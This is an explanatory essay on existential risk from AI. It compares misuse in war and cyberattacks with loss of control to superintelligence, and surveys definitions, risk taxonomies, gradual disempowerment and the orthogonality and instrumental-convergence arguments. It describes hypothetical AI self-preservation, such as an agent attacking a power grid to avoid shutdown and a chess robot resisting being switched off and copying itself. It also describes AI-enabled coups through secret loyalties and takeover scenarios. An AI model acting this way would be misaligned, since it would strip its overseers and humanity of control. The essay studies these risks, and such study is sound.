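# Existential Risk from Advanced AI: Misuse in War and Cyberattack Compared with Loss of Control to Superintelligence

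## What makes a risk existential and irreversible

Existential risk from advanced AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or some other loss from which humanity never recovers. People worry about two different forms of it. One is misuse, in which a person or government uses an AI system to do harm, above all in war or cyberattacks, and the system does what its user wants. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's interests and nobody can any longer correct, stop or replace them. Misuse already happens, but it is hard to see how it would end humanity, whereas loss of control would threaten humanity fairly directly but has never been seen in full. Comparing the two requires a common standard for what makes a disaster existential, which depends mostly on whether people can recover.

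A language model, the basis of most current general-purpose AI, is an AI system that learns from text to produce text. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that agents, unlike earlier generative models, act directly on their surroundings and on other computer systems. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend. A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field. None of these terms implies that a machine is conscious or hates anyone, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a catastrophe would require neither.

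### The definitions and the three endpoints

The idea of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*. He sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people a risk threatens, and by intensity, meaning how badly it would affect each of them. An endurable disaster may destroy a great deal, but people either recover from it or find ways to cope. A terminal one kills its targets or cripples them for good, so a life sentence in prison counts as terminal for the person who serves it. The examples in the grid are Bostrom's own:

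| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

An existential risk, in Bostrom's words, is one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He calls a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years extremely horrible, but excludes both because humanity could eventually recover, even though such an empire could well be terminal for the people it persecutes. He excludes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan for the same reason, while the effects of an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have lasted long enough to qualify. AI weapons could therefore make a war far deadlier without making it an existential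 risk.

Whether something counts as a risk also depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This was in fact impossible, but Bostrom still lists the test as the first existential risk that humans created, because the outcome had some probability given what was known then. By this standard, an AI scenario can count as an existential risk even if it later turns out to be impossible. This is a low bar, and meeting it implies nothing about how large the risk is.

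In 2013, Bostrom revised the definition to refer to "premature" extinction and to potential "for desirable future development". The word "premature" was needed because humanity will eventually die out whatever it does, if only in the heat death of the universe, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks more briefly as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He also excludes new dark ages, terrible as they would be.

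Bostrom's wording is awkward to apply to AI. A machine that killed everyone and kept running would arguably be intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a literal reading would class this case as lost potential rather than extinction. Greaves deals with this by adding "sentient" to the description of what must survive. She also accepts that replacing humans with machines that are just as intelligent and sentient need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Many people will object to that, but a definition that protects only *Homo sapiens* seems worse, because it would treat the species' own gradual evolution into something else as a disaster.

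Ord describes three ways humanity could lose its potential: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilization survives in a terrible form. Sienicki and Sienicki keep extinction and collapse but replace dystopia with permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its own future and every realistic way of regaining it, even if people remain numerous and prosperous.

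Dystopia and disempowerment overlap but differ. If a human dictator controlled the whole world through AI surveillance, most people would live in a dystopia, but some humans would still be in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how widely people must share influence before humanity as a whole can be said to have it. If a machine looked after everyone well but accepted no instructions, humans would have permanently lost power. How bad that would be depends on how much one values self-government, and Sienicki and Sienicki concede that classifying this case involves a value judgment. Misuse seems to lead more naturally to the dictator and misalignment to the machine. Not everyone treats these outcomes as equivalent to extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, describes the dystopian scenarios as "more esoteric" and concentrates on the ones that bear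 on extinction.

### How permanent is permanent?

All of these definitions depend on permanence, but nobody living in the aftermath of a disaster can know how long it will last. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, illustrate this problem with two imaginary regimes. In one, a totalitarian government takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano kills everyone. Bostrom's definition sensibly dates the catastrophe to the takeover rather than the eruption, because the takeover did most of the damage.

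The other regime is the same except that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. If the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe and people later escape, the loss was not permanent, so it seems that no existential catastrophe took place. But if the takeover doesn't count, the term excludes exactly the kind of event that people worried about existential risk want to avoid.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that humanity's potential is a matter of degree. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large share of the future's expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

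Suppose, for illustration, that humanity's future has an expected value of 80 units, where immediate extinction is zero. A regime then takes over, leaving a 5 percent chance that people escape to a future worth 80 and a 95 percent chance of a future worth nothing. Expected value drops from 80 to 4, a loss of 95 percent, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, even if people later escape. If escape then becomes impossible, expected value falls from 4 to zero, which is a second existential catastrophe. If people do escape, it rises from 4 back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

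Greaves suggests setting the threshold for a "large fraction" at 90 percent, but says that 50 percent would also be reasonable and accepts that any figure is somewhat arbitrary. The choice matters for intermediate losses. With a 30 percent chance of escape, the takeover lowers expected value to 24, a loss of 70 percent, which counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50 percent threshold but not at 90 percent. Ord deliberately leaves his own threshold vague in a passage quoted in a post for Convergence Analysis, a research group. He requires that "very little remains" of humanity's potential, and he explicitly includes collapses with a remote chance of recovery.

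Greaves also makes the comparison with extinction exact. Write V for the expected value of the future before an event, V(C) for its expected value if the event happens, and V(X) for its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe when

V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X)),

where α is the chosen fraction. For the regime with the 5 percent escape route and α at 90 percent, the left side is 76 and the right side is 72, so the regime qualifies. The formula also takes in outcomes worse than extinction. A regime that filled the future with misery might have an expected value of −40, a loss of 150 percent. One weakness is that the benchmark only works if extinction would itself be enormously bad, and, as she notes, some ethical views deny this.

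Greaves argues that humanity's "potential" cannot be defined without probabilities, because the notion, once properly repaired, amounts to expected value. If potential means the best future that remains possible, then a dictatorship that humanity has about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing does not reduce it, since that best future is still possible. Yet such a takeover is clearly the kind of event that the term "existential catastrophe" is meant to cover. Greaves also considers defining potential as how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. This definition fails too, because the reason to fear a lasting dictatorship is that humanity will not follow that course.

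Another option is to call an event existential if it in fact destroys most of the value of the future, whatever was expected beforehand. People could then never be sure at the time which events qualify. The definition also includes some strange cases. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of those children might set up a permanent world tyranny. The helpful act would then count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little odd but still considers the definition a viable alternative.

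Expected value has a puzzle of its own, because expectations depend on evidence. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that powerful AI has made permanent, though only the inner circle knows it, and everyone else goes on hoping for a successful revolt. Then the truth gets out. People's estimate of their future collapses, and a careless version of the definition would call the discovery a catastrophe, when the real one was the takeover. Her remedy is to ask how much worse an event would *make* things, and to disregard how much worse it makes them look. (The technical name is counterfactual imaging. It adjusts the probabilities for what the event would cause and ignores what the event is merely evidence of.)

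Greaves's last case leads her to restore permanence to the definition. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as great as in extinction, but humanity's later future is intact. To exclude such cases, Greaves settles on "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". A loss is permanent in this sense if the expected loss extends across the whole future, even if rescue remains possible. If an unlikely rescue came, she would describe the events as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe.

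As Cotton-Barratt and Ord say, the definitions agree in most cases. The usual definition, extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, is good enough so long as "permanent" has this probabilistic sense. That sense matters quite a lot for AI, because nobody could prove that a machine takeover was permanent, but one can ask how much it would lower the chance of a good future.

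### From disaster to permanent loss

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, break the route to extinction into steps. A disaster has to start, which means getting past prevention. It has to grow to a global scale in spite of whatever people do in response. Then it has to overcome humanity's resilience, either by killing everyone or by preventing a long-term recovery. If c is the probability that the disaster starts, g the probability that it goes global once it has started, and e the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, then the probability of extinction is

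p = c × g × e.

Halving any one of the three factors halves p, and if one is tiny, p is tiny however large the other two are. Cyberattacks get past prevention all the time, so for them c is hardly in doubt, but g is, and e even more so.

The last step to extinction is hard because people live almost everywhere, and some are isolated for months at a time or have years of stored food. A disaster that killed everyone directly would have to reach submarine crews, people in disaster shelters and isolated peoples. A disaster could also cause extinction indirectly. A nuclear winter might stop crops from growing for so long that everyone starved, or a permanent collapse of civilization might leave survivors unable to withstand a later disaster that an advanced society would have easily survived. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat the likelihood of such a collapse as an important open question.

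An act can be irreversible without causing an irreversible loss. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies, so Casper and colleagues describe the spread of the risk as irreversible. Publication removes one opportunity for prevention, but it does not determine whether society can withstand the misuse that follows. This is one reason they now give societal resilience its own heading among their research priorities.

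Sienicki and Sienicki use a simpler form that covers collapse and disempowerment as well as extinction. Let P be the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe, and let Q be the probability that humanity, once the catastrophe has happened, avoids all three permanent endpoints. The existential risk that runs through the catastrophe is then

P × (1 − Q).

This is the ordinary multiplication rule for probabilities, and it forecasts nothing until somebody supplies the numbers. (A full total needs a second term for permanent losses that involve no such catastrophe, as when people gradually hand their decisions over to machines.)

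Suppose, purely for illustration, that a vast cyberattack on power and food supplies has a 10 percent chance of happening this century and, if it happens, a 0.1 percent chance of causing humanity permanent loss. Its existential risk is 0.10 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. If a takeover by a hostile AI system has a 1 percent chance of happening and a 50 percent chance of then causing permanent loss, its existential risk is 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. The takeover carries fifty times the existential risk of the cyberattack, even though it is ten times less likely to happen.

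The two risks can have the same expected death toll but differ in how much of humanity's future would be lost. Suppose the cyberattack has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 400 million people. Suppose the takeover has a 1% chance of happening and would kill all 8 billion people in the half of cases where humanity fails to recover, and nobody in the other half. The expected toll is 40 million for each.

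However, this ranking depends on the guesses for Q. If the chance of recovery from the cyberattack is lowered to 90 percent, its existential risk becomes 1 in 100, twice that of the takeover. People who disagree about whether misuse or loss of control is the greater existential danger may therefore be disagreeing about how well civilization would recover from disasters it has never experienced. Societies learned to manage fires, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, but experience will not settle this disagreement because, as Bostrom argues, an existential disaster leaves nobody able to learn from it.

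Sienicki and Sienicki warn that Q can also mislead because a useful safety measure may make it look worse. If the two disasters are mutually exclusive, the original figures give an overall catastrophe probability of 11 percent and an average Q of about 95 percent. Halving the probability of the cyberattack slightly lowers total existential risk, but Q also falls to about 92 percent, because a larger share of the remaining catastrophes are hard to recover from. Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that the loss is permanent. Anyone who claims a permanent loss has to explain why the realistic ways to recover would remain unavailable.

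A disaster may be irreversible because something keeps blocking recovery. If survivors get fifty independent chances to rebuild over the following centuries, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the probability that all fifty fail is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about half a percent. If an opponent watches for each attempt and cuts its chance of success to 0.1 percent, the probability that all fifty fail rises to about 95 percent. These figures are made up, but the effect does not depend much on them. Survivors usually recover because they can keep trying, and an active opponent can take away that advantage.

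Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reserve the term "agency risk" for disasters in which a deliberate actor tries to reach everyone, and they note that such an actor can anticipate and respond to people's plans for survival. Their example is an AI agent that kills humans to stop them from interfering with its objectives, a scenario they call speculative. They classify an engineered pandemic differently because the pathogen reaches people by being carried by other people. A virus cannot plan against those who hide from it, and a terrorist who releases one might want to pursue survivors but will rarely have the means to reach every shelter, or live long enough to stop the survivors' grandchildren from rebuilding. A sufficiently capable AI agent of the kind they describe would push e toward 1 in a way that few weapons could.

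This does not line up exactly with the divide between misuse and loss of control. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that the deliberate actor could be human, and a dictatorship with AI surveillance would oppose every attempt to escape it for as long as it lasted. Loss of control is also not always permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for situations in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If it is only costly, people can take charge again, and the episode, however bad, belongs with the world wars among the disasters humanity can endure.

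## How immediate misuse is distinguished from long-term risk

In May 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that people should take highly intelligent machines more seriously. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, published in The Independent, they wrote that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Their short-term worry was weapons that choose and kill their own targets. In the long term, they worried about machines that keep redesigning themselves until they can outwit human researchers and leaders.

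Some companies still divide the subject in much the same way. The South Korean internet firm NAVER sorts most feared harms into "loss of control" and "misuse", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults it for not breaking loss of control down further. NAVER defines loss of control by its result, the severe disempowerment of the human species, but defines misuse by what people do, such as developing biochemical weapons. A dictator who used AI to disempower everyone else would therefore fit both definitions.

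The distinction between immediate misuse and long-term risk mixes four questions: when the harm happens, who or what intends it, how capable the AI system must be, and how bad and reversible the result is. Misuse is usually described as harm that people are already causing on purpose with ordinary AI systems, and from which society recovers. Loss of control is usually described as permanent harm in the far future, caused by a superintelligence pursuing its own goals.

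But the answers don't have to go together. AI agents have already attacked computer systems without anyone telling them to, as in the Hugging Face incident, and none of those agents was a superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that systems with little autonomy can do severe harm when misused. Algorithms already in use might make some inequalities irreversible. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think researchers may have neglected this possibility because it is neither clearly near-term nor clearly long-term.

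Prunkl and Whittlestone identify four things that people mean by "near-term" and "long-term": how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how extreme they are and how certain they are. The first three roughly match the questions above. They leave out intent because they are sorting research on AI ethics in general. One definition they quote defines near-term issues by date and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is, so the two terms are not opposites.

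The distinction between immediate and long-term risk has caused misunderstandings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important and useful it is to work on the problem today.

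Distinguishing the two kinds of risk by how certain they are also causes problems. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper, ranks risks from "observable" to speculative, and classes misaligned superintelligence as hypothetical, with no observed impact. Nobody has observed a misaligned superintelligence, but any ranking by observed harm will put existential risks near the bottom, including all-out nuclear war, because no existential catastrophe has happened yet.

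### Sorting risks by cause

Some classifications sort risks by cause rather than by date. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), most analysts recognized two causes, misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, and in the clearest cases maliciously. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third cause, structure, meaning the incentives and pressures that a technology creates for everyone.

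Their main example is the First World War. On one interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause it, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the example shows what a structural cause would look like. Changing the behaviour of one attacker or one engineer would greatly reduce a risk that comes from misuse or an accident, but a structural risk stays about the same whoever is in that position.

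An apparent accident can have structural causes too. Before an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, its sensors detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car compare badly with competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

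Negligence of this kind is hard to classify if accident and misuse are the only categories. One commenter on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* reads it as saying that much of the existential risk, maybe most of it, comes from negligent but unintended events, which would fall between the two. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that calling something an accident does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

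Later classifications divide the causes differently. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use four categories: malicious use, an AI race in which competition pushes people to take risks, organizational failures, and rogue AI that its makers cannot control. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use three: misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, which arises from the way AI fits into society as a whole. They treat races and accidents as amplifiers of every other risk.

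A cyberattack on a power grid could fit almost any category in these schemes. The four versions below are invented, and some of the placements are debatable.

| Version of the attack | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists tell an AI agent to cut the power | misuse | malicious use | misuse |
| Two rival states automate their cyberattacks out of fear of each other, and a false alarm sets them off | structure | AI race | systemic risk |
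| A company loses track of a hacking agent during a test | accident | organizational risk | accident, as an amplifier |
| An agent attacks the grid to keep people from switching it off | accident | rogue AI | misalignment |

The oldest scheme puts the last two versions in the same category, although better procedures might prevent only one of them. Real attacks are also hard to classify. In 2015 a Russian military unit hacked the Ukrainian power grid and left over 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. The hackers clearly meant to do harm, but Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the case under the AI race, along with other forms of military competition.

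Grey and Segerie treat severity as a separate dimension because none of these causes determines how bad the result would be. They call a disaster catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. One example they give is AI-written malware that cripples a country's infrastructure.

### Harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how an attack on power grids could contribute to an existential catastrophe without any superintelligence. It contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. Under that hypothesis, the superintelligence has access to factories, markets and power grids, so the disruption quickly reaches every part of society. Each gain in computing power also makes the next gain easier, and nothing slows the process.

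On the accumulative hypothesis, many different AI systems each do limited damage. One might flood the news with forgeries while another unsettles the financial markets. Each disturbance spreads only through the parts of society connected to it, but there it combines with others. For example, people who have stopped trusting the news will not believe a government that tells them their bank is safe. Institutions become less and less able to correct problems, until a fairly modest shock can cause a collapse from which society never recovers.

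Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged video has made sensible public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, markets crash, and riots break out. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organize a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The attack may still be ordinary misuse, but the earlier harms have left society much less able to recover from it.

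This scenario is less gradual than the hypothesis requires. An attack that blacked out three continents would be a catastrophe in any society, so it does not really show how a modest shock could be fatal. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as an example of how quickly a local crisis becomes global. But the world recovered from COVID-19. Interconnection makes a disaster more likely to spread globally, and she needs a separate argument to show that the damage would be permanent. She accepts that the hypothesis still needs testing, and proposes computer simulations of how the harms interact.

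Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a takeover or even a crash. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent.

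If AI works better and more cheaply than people, firms that insist on human oversight will lose business to firms that don't, and most income will no longer go to workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that profit from the change can spend some of that money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to use the state to protect their economic position.

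Disempowerment might at first be only relative, with people living well on investments or a basic income while machines make more and more of the decisions. It would become absolute if AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, and think absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction.

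The loss would be hard to reverse because people would have nothing left to withhold. Even the most oppressive systems in history needed human labour, which gave people some influence, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Humanity could lose its influence even if nobody used AI maliciously and every system did exactly what its owner wanted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this process as unintentional and spread across many AI systems. Much of the effort to manage it would therefore have to come after the systems are built, and focus on how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

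Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. New technologies also provoke resistance, and people do not have to use something just because it has been invented. He expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, because people will react to what they think is coming.

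Kulveit and colleagues answer that people who resist competitive pressure will eventually lose out to people who don't. That seems right for the late stages, when human labour hardly matters. Early on, though, workers can still strike and voters can still remove a government, so much depends on whether people object while they have leverage. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth, unopposed decline seem less likely, but people could still resist and lose.

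### Cases that fall on both sides

An accident in a military system could happen with present technology, but nobody would intend it. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the alarm could have started a nuclear war if an AI system had been in charge. They also fear a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars of share value vanished within minutes. Automated defence systems could turn an error into a war just as quickly, before anyone could step in.

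People would then have lost control of machines much less capable than themselves, at least for a while. Whether the war became an existential catastrophe would depend on its size and aftermath. The pressure to automate is structural because it comes from competition between states. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

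Someone could also release an uncontrolled agent on purpose. In 2023, one month after the language model GPT-4 was released, an open-source project called ChaosGPT turned it into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". The agent gathered research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but it could not plan long-term, hack or spread itself. Today's agents are far better at planning and hacking. Releasing a sufficiently capable agent would begin as misuse, because the agent would be doing what its user wants, but would end as loss of control, because even the user could not stop it. Some people would not regard this outcome as a harm. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the AI scientist Richard Sutton, who thinks that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that "we should not resist succession".

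A third possibility is that a small group uses superintelligence to seize power. Dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups*, a post summarizing a longer report, explains how AI could end this dependence. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders, or build secret loyalties into systems that everyone else trusts. They could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, weapons design and hacking. In the post's fictional example, the head of a US government AI project has each generation of AI systems secretly make the next one loyal to him. Eventually the military's robots obey him too, and he orders them to surround the White House.

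A coup like this would be misuse, but it could require a superintelligence, and the resulting regime could last indefinitely. Machine soldiers might never mutiny, and Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI could keep a regime in power after its dictator dies, a time when many regimes have been vulnerable.

Commenters on *AI-enabled coups* disagreed about how a human coup compares with a takeover by AI itself. Suppose that a human takeover would destroy 10 percent of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it. One commenter argued that if the chance of an AI takeover is otherwise above 10 percent, a human coup that prevented it would be an improvement. Someone replied that the leader of such a coup has to trust AI with the army, giving a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to take over. If the system hands power back to the leader, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover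 was unlikely anyway. The post's author doesn't accept the starting assumption, and has argued that one person ruling the world might be even worse than AI doing so.

In one scenario, it is unclear whether a human or the AI systems have taken over. The AI systems might keep a human leader in place because he is useful in international politics, and he might sincerely believe he is in charge. The coup would look like human misuse until the AI systems no longer needed him.

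### The power itself

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that people pay too much attention to whether an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would escape control. He sees the basic danger as the power that such systems confer, whether humans or machines use it.

Nielsen's argument starts from the fact that a deep understanding of nature can be used for good or ill. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and modern medicine, and also to nuclear weapons. Superintelligence would greatly speed up discovery, and one discovery might be what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology capable of ending humanity. Well-behaved AI systems might refuse to reveal it, but somebody would build a system that didn't, or retrain an existing one to comply. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model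 much more helpful for producing pandemic viruses.

After that, a single group that wanted to use the recipe would be enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse, and police found that it had enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill more than four million people. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13. The cult was not nearly competent enough to do what it intended, and Nielsen worries that superintelligence would make such a group competent enough.

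If Nielsen is right, people who find rogue machines implausible are wrong to conclude that superintelligence is safe. Alignment work, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could even be counterproductive. Nielsen grants that it reduces some risks but argues that it also makes superintelligence easier to develop commercially, which hastens the discovery of dangerous knowledge.

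There are several objections, some of which Nielsen raises himself. One is that very few people want to destroy the world, and the authorities can watch those who do. Another is that institutions have usually dealt with the problems that new technologies cause, and this time they would have superintelligent help. Nielsen answers that far more people want power over others than want ruin, and that competition for such power could be just as dangerous. Institutions also need time to adapt, and a sudden jump in capabilities might not give them any. No one knows whether a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen thinks it likely, an acquaintance he respects thinks it extremely unlikely, and he admits that neither can prove it.

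His argument also seems weaker for existential risk in the strict sense. He uses the term as shorthand for a range of disasters, some of which would kill hundreds of millions of people rather than everyone, and humanity could recover from many of those. Recovery also depends on who directs the power, because an AI agent with its own goals could keep preventing it long after the damage from a cult's virus had ended. The case against alignment work depends on how much that work speeds up superintelligence compared with how much risk it removes, and he doesn't estimate either. But he is right that an obedient superintelligence would not be safe if the wrong people gave it orders.

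### Why "long-term" is a poor label

Writing in The Independent in 2014, Hawking and his co-authors compared superintelligence to an alien civilization that had announced it would arrive in a few decades. Many people now expect superintelligence within years. Grey and Segerie note that leading companies say they will achieve artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match humans at most tasks, within the decade. Even *Humanity in the Age of AI*, which regards warnings of extinction as ideology, puts misaligned superintelligence "5-10+ years" away. Ten years is a short time to negotiate a treaty or rebuild a power grid, so a government that treats the problem as "long-term" may start preparing too late.

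Gradual disempowerment is hard to date, because it could begin with AI systems already on the market and take decades to become irreversible. "Long-term" fairly describes how long the consequences of an existential catastrophe would last, but is a poor guide to when the danger begins.

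## The theoretical case that superintelligence could end human control

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the case for fearing one rests mainly on argument. The usual version has four premises:

1. A very intelligent system could have almost any goal.
2. Almost any goal would give such a system reasons to survive, gather resources and resist interference.
3. Developers cannot reliably train a system to have the goals they intend.
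4. A sufficiently capable system would prevail over people who tried to stop it.

If all four premises hold, people could lose control of a superintelligence even if its makers had good intentions. Critics have disputed every premise. Several of their objections refute a strong version of a premise but not a weaker one, and the weaker versions may be enough to justify serious worry but not confidence that people would lose control.

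### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise, although people often assume it would be. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a system could use to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows minor exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a clever system whose goal was to become stupid might not stay clever for long.

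The orthogonality thesis is compatible with objective morality. Bostrom grants that there may be moral facts that any fully rational being would understand and act on, but a machine could plan extremely well without being fully rational in that sense. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal decision-maker that no real computer could run, but he argues that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals too.

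Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Orthogonality is plausible if intelligence is only skill at reaching given goals. But they argue that a machine would need general intelligence to outwit humanity, and in people that includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. A machine with that ability might give up a goal such as counting sand. If so, the argument doesn't work under any single meaning of the word.

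A system could examine its goals and still keep them, because it would have to judge them by standards it already had. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, and learning what people mean by "good" would not make it try to win. The skills that would make a machine dangerous, such as hacking and strategy, also seem to be mostly skills at reaching whatever goals it has.

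So the orthogonality thesis probably holds, but it establishes very little. Bostrom says it concerns what is logically possible, and Carlsmith notes that intelligence and good goals could still go together in practice. The thesis implies that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals, but it doesn't show that any particular system would be dangerous.

### What almost any goal requires

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is turned off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off. It also has reasons to break into other computers, copy itself and take resources. Omohundro expects it to behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its designers are very careful.

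Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals, because those goals improve their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Omohundro had called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because people can pursue an intermediate goal without having a drive to do so. His example is filling out a tax return, which most people do because not doing it would interfere with their other plans.

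The best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could have reason to harm people without being hostile to them, because they might switch it off and their bodies and cities contain material it could use. A more modest goal might not remove the danger. Bostrom considers a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check and recheck the count, as long as this didn't interfere with its goal.

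Bostrom's thesis applies most strongly to a superintelligence with no serious opposition. He does not think every agent would try to conquer the universe, since expansion may not be worthwhile for a system that lacks advanced technology or faces equally powerful rivals. An agent might even change its own final goals, for instance to persuade others that it would keep a bargain.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the instrumental convergence thesis in *Instrumental divergence* by asking what agents with randomly selected desires would do. He finds that such agents would be biased towards preserving their desires and towards choices that leave them more choices later, though they wouldn't be guaranteed to act this way. But disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer other agents to deal with. The size of any bias also depends on how the desires are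 selected.

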